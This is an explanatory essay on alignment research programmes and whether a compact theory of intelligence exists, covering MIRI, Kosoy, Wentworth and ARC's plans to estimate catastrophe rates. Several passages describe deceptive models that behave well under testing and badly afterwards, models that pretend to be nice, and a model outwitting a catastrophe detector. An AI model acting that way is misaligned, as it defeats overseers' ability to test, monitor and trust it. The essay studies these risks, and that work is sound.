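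## What happens to theory-first alignment if there is no compact theory?

Some researchers have hoped to make AI safe by finding a theory of intelligence or agency before building very capable systems. Salamon and colleagues wrote in 2010 that this hope depends on whether AI design follows from simple principles. If it does, people may be able to build transparent systems that are demonstrably safe even far above the human level. If it doesn't, they expected AI to be "too complicated to allow proofs or advance control".

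They thought the answer would also affect how AI develops. If intelligence has simple principles, human-level AI would come from a conceptual breakthrough, so there would be little warning. Progress beyond the human level could also be sudden, because superhuman AIs would be much better than people at designing still better AIs. Researchers who studied the brain would learn to build something like it before they could copy a whole brain in software. If there are no simple principles, AI would develop gradually, from black-box methods and heuristics copied from the brain.

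AI can be too complicated for proofs even if intelligence isn't. Today's AI is a black box that owes more to computing power and general learning methods than to any theory of intelligence, though engineers did not have to copy the brain's heuristics to build it. Intelligence may still have a compact theory that nobody has found, and companies may build AI without it because training a network is easier than understanding one.

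### What each programme needs

The best-known theory-first programme is *agent foundations*. In 2013 it became the main focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI's researchers looked for a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and choose, even when reasoning about itself. This account can make AI safe only if ideal reasoning has a compact theory and powerful AI systems resemble the ideal closely enough for the theory to apply.

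Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda gives more weight to learning. Kosoy wants to prove that an agent with limited computing power will learn to do well in a broad class of environments, and to use such proofs to design safe agents. This requires a compact theory of both ideal reasoning and learning. It also requires a learning method that satisfies the theory's assumptions and is efficient enough to be useful.

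Wentworth's programme depends mainly on the world having a compact structure, in the form of natural latents that capable minds learn. Researchers would still have to find those latents inside each network.

MIRI has given up most of its own theory-first research. In January 2024, it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In a poll of most of its researchers a few months earlier, the median forecast was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away. The agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that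 MIRI was now trying to persuade governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

MIRI did not conclude that intelligence has no compact theory. Even a short, correct theory is no help with systems that companies will build in ten years if it takes 50 years to find. Research on the same questions continues elsewhere. Abram Demski, who was on the MIRI team, mentors new researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme. Work on natural latents produced a new proof in August 2026.

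### Four cases

If trained networks have a compact theory, all these programmes benefit. Researchers could check whether a model makes plans, what the plans aim at and how closely its reasoning matches the ideal. Kosoy could test whether real networks satisfy the assumptions of the proofs. Wentworth could look for the part of a network that represents people, for example, and define a goal in terms of it. But someone would still have to decide what goal a network should have, because knowing its current goal doesn't settle that.

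A theory might instead cover only systems designed to be tidy, like Deep Blue. Agent foundations and Kosoy's agenda would keep most of their scientific value, and Wentworth's work could help designers specify goals. But this would make people safer only if developers built tidy systems instead of training networks. A company that tried would probably fall behind, because its competitors could keep adding computing power to a method that already works. Theory-first alignment would then depend on an agreement to wait, which is what MIRI now wants.

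If only the learning process has a compact theory, we would understand training but not the networks it produces. More of Kosoy's programme would survive than of the others, because theorists can prove a limit on a learner's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best strategy, without describing what is inside the learner. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit of reward per step, and theorists prove that its regret over a million steps is at most 1,000 units. The agent loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, but the proof doesn't rule out a single mistake that loses all 1,000 units. Theorists could count a disaster as a far larger loss than that, but the limit would then be much harder to prove, because an agent that learns by trial and error may have to make a mistake to find out that it is one.

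A theory of learning might also help developers change training to produce safer models. Simon and colleagues hope that theirs will help explain how and why the mechanisms inside networks form. Wentworth could combine such a theory with facts about the world to predict which concepts a network will learn. Agent foundations would be useful only if training pushes networks towards ideal reasoning. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), warns in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that very capable models may learn to pursue whatever their training rewards, however developers arrange its details. If so, a theory of learning could predict the problem without offering a solution.

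In the worst case, no compact theory covers any system efficient enough to use. Theorists could still prove that some plans can't work. Agent foundations would still have its definitions and warnings, but Kosoy's proofs would apply only to learners that are too slow to use. Wentworth's programme could survive, because the world may have natural summaries even if every mind that learns them has no simple structure. Researchers would then have to search for those summaries in each network by experiment.

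### Explanations nobody can read

ARC, a small research group in Berkeley, has a plan that doesn't need a compact theory. It expects a network's behaviour to have an explanation, but the explanation may be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Algorithms would find the explanation, and other algorithms would use it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes using the explanations to estimate how often a model would produce a catastrophic output. Developers would build a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, and then train the model to make catastrophes as rare as possible. If one input in 10^18 leads to a catastrophe, developers would need about 10^18 random tests to see a single case. But suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three things happen together, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If developers can tell from the model's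 structure that the three are independent, they can estimate each chance separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results to get 10^−18.

ARC hopes that something similar is possible for every network. Under its *matching sampling principle*, every network has an explanation at most about as long as its list of weights, and an algorithm can use that explanation to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing with the same amount of computation. ARC expects to do much better than random testing on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

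The algorithm must also never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, the algorithm can't conclude that the network usually outputs 1 unless the explanation gives a reason. This restriction helps with safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every test and badly afterwards.

### No outrageous coincidences

ARC's belief that such explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output.

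Suppose a circuit turns 3n binary digits into 3n binary digits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be about 10^−445.

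Some circuits avoid such outputs for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that a single fast program can check reasons of every kind. The program would accept at least one explanation for every circuit with the surprising property, but none for 99% of random circuits.

The explanation's length can grow as a fixed power of the circuit's size, so the explanation can be longer than the circuit. ARC thinks a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but an explanation that long still isn't compact. So the conjecture could be true even if most circuits and networks have no short explanation.

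If the conjecture required the program to reject all circuits without the property, rather than just 99% of random circuits, it would imply that every logic puzzle with no solution has a reasonably short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this. ARC's weaker version is more plausible. ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction if this version turned out to be false. Even if it is true, the explanations may be impractically hard to find.

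Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a setting closer to AI. They proved that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. A striking pattern in the outputs of such a network would also be an outrageous coincidence, which again raises the question of whether it must have an explanation.

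### The price of a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small networks they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47.

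A proof here is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 methods, including these three:

| Method | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use an account of how the parts work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the networks made the proofs millions of times shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed lower accuracy. The networks were almost perfectly accurate, so the shortfall comes from gaps in the explanation. Each network contains small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose 100 parts each push a score up or down by 1 at random. The total is usually around 10 in either direction, and it reaches +50 less than one time in a million.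 But unless we can prove that the parts don't all push the same way, we have to allow for a total of 100.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since proved useful guarantees for networks that do modular addition and similar tasks. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. They wrote these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to doing the same for larger models. The paper proposes using a *crosscoder* instead, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but finds features shared by several layers.

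ARC gives up on proof. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that it is hard to prove a *lack* of structure. Mathematicians believe without proof that all ten digits are equally common in pi, because they see no reason why any digit should be more common. ARC similarly assumes that there is no structure until an explanation identifies some. In the example with 100 parts, it would expect a total of around 10, and revise this if someone showed that the parts push in the same direction. This avoids the worst-case assumption but loses the guarantee. The estimate will be wrong if the network has structure that the explanation missed, and a dangerous model might have such structure.

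### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. A single neuron shows why this can work. Suppose the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. Its average output is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, while an estimate from a hundred random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

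Wu and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to whole networks. They estimated the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons in one layer, used these to estimate the same quantities in the next, and so on. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, at computing budgets that varied by a factor of up to ten million. The advantage was greater for rarer events, which is encouraging because a catastrophe should be very rare.

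But random weights have no learned structure to explain. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the final set of weights, though it had not fully solved even this case. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, wrote that year that in identifying learned structure, the group doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He added that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

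Winer also explains why ARC wants to build its explanations during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were this opaque, studying them after training would be hopeless, but an algorithm that ran during training could still record each piece of structure as it formed.

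David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that its plan will work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi points out that some behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and ARC can accept this without further explanation. But if ARC also accepted without explanation that the model behaves nicely when asked, it could fail to notice that the model is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which behaviours can be left unexplained.

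An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group now wants to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the data as given. It would prefer those facts to be as simple as possible, like "Obama follows Barack" rather than "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model. This goal is clearer than the earlier one but also more ambitious. ARC can't test it properly until it can explain networks trained on purely mathematical tasks.

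Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts the overall chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Must engineering be enough?

If there is no compact theory, engineering might not be enough to align AI. Christiano guesses a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC's long explanations are meant as a backup for that case. Governments could also stop companies from building broadly superhuman AI, as MIRI proposes.

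Alignment may still be possible without a theory. Christiano's guess leaves a 70 to 80% chance that existing methods could in principle work, though developers might not apply them well enough. One commenter objected that these methods don't even align today's models, so it makes no sense to say they will scale. Christiano answered that the test is whether developers can get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. An AI could pass this test without sharing our values, so people may not need the understanding that a theory of intelligence would give them.

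Sceptics about a compact theory can also hope for a theory of just one safety property. An electrician can rely on a fuse to cut off a dangerous current without knowing how the appliance works. Similarly, to estimate the probability of catastrophe, ARC would only have to estimate how often a model's outputs would set off the detector, without explaining how the model writes poems or proves theorems.

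This may be less of a shortcut than it seems. A fuse works because every dangerous current must pass through it, but a catastrophe could come from almost any of a model's abilities, so ARC still wants to explain the whole network. A model smarter than the detector might also find a catastrophic action that the detector classifies as safe. Even an accurate estimate of how often the detector goes off would then understate the risk.

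In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with people who conclude from the messiness of present models that a theory of intelligence would be useless. They treat the messiness of ChatGPT only as a reason not to scale up something like it to superintelligence. People could probably develop a mature science of intelligence and use it to solve alignment, in their view, but they think this matters mainly for deciding what to do after the race to build superintelligence has stopped.

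They are right that one messy mind doesn't show that all minds must be messy. But theory has a role in their answer only if the halt lasts long enough for someone to find the theory and build an intelligible system. Christiano expects that even a good effort to buy time will probably gain months or years, not decades. A company also can't use a theory of tidy minds to determine whether the network it has just trained is safe to release.

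AI might make those months or years more productive. Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, which weakens MIRI's argument that theory will arrive too late. But AI is also speeding up the development of more dangerous systems. Christiano also warns that AI systems may keep producing conceptual research that only looks good, and that people may not be able to check it fast enough to rely on it.
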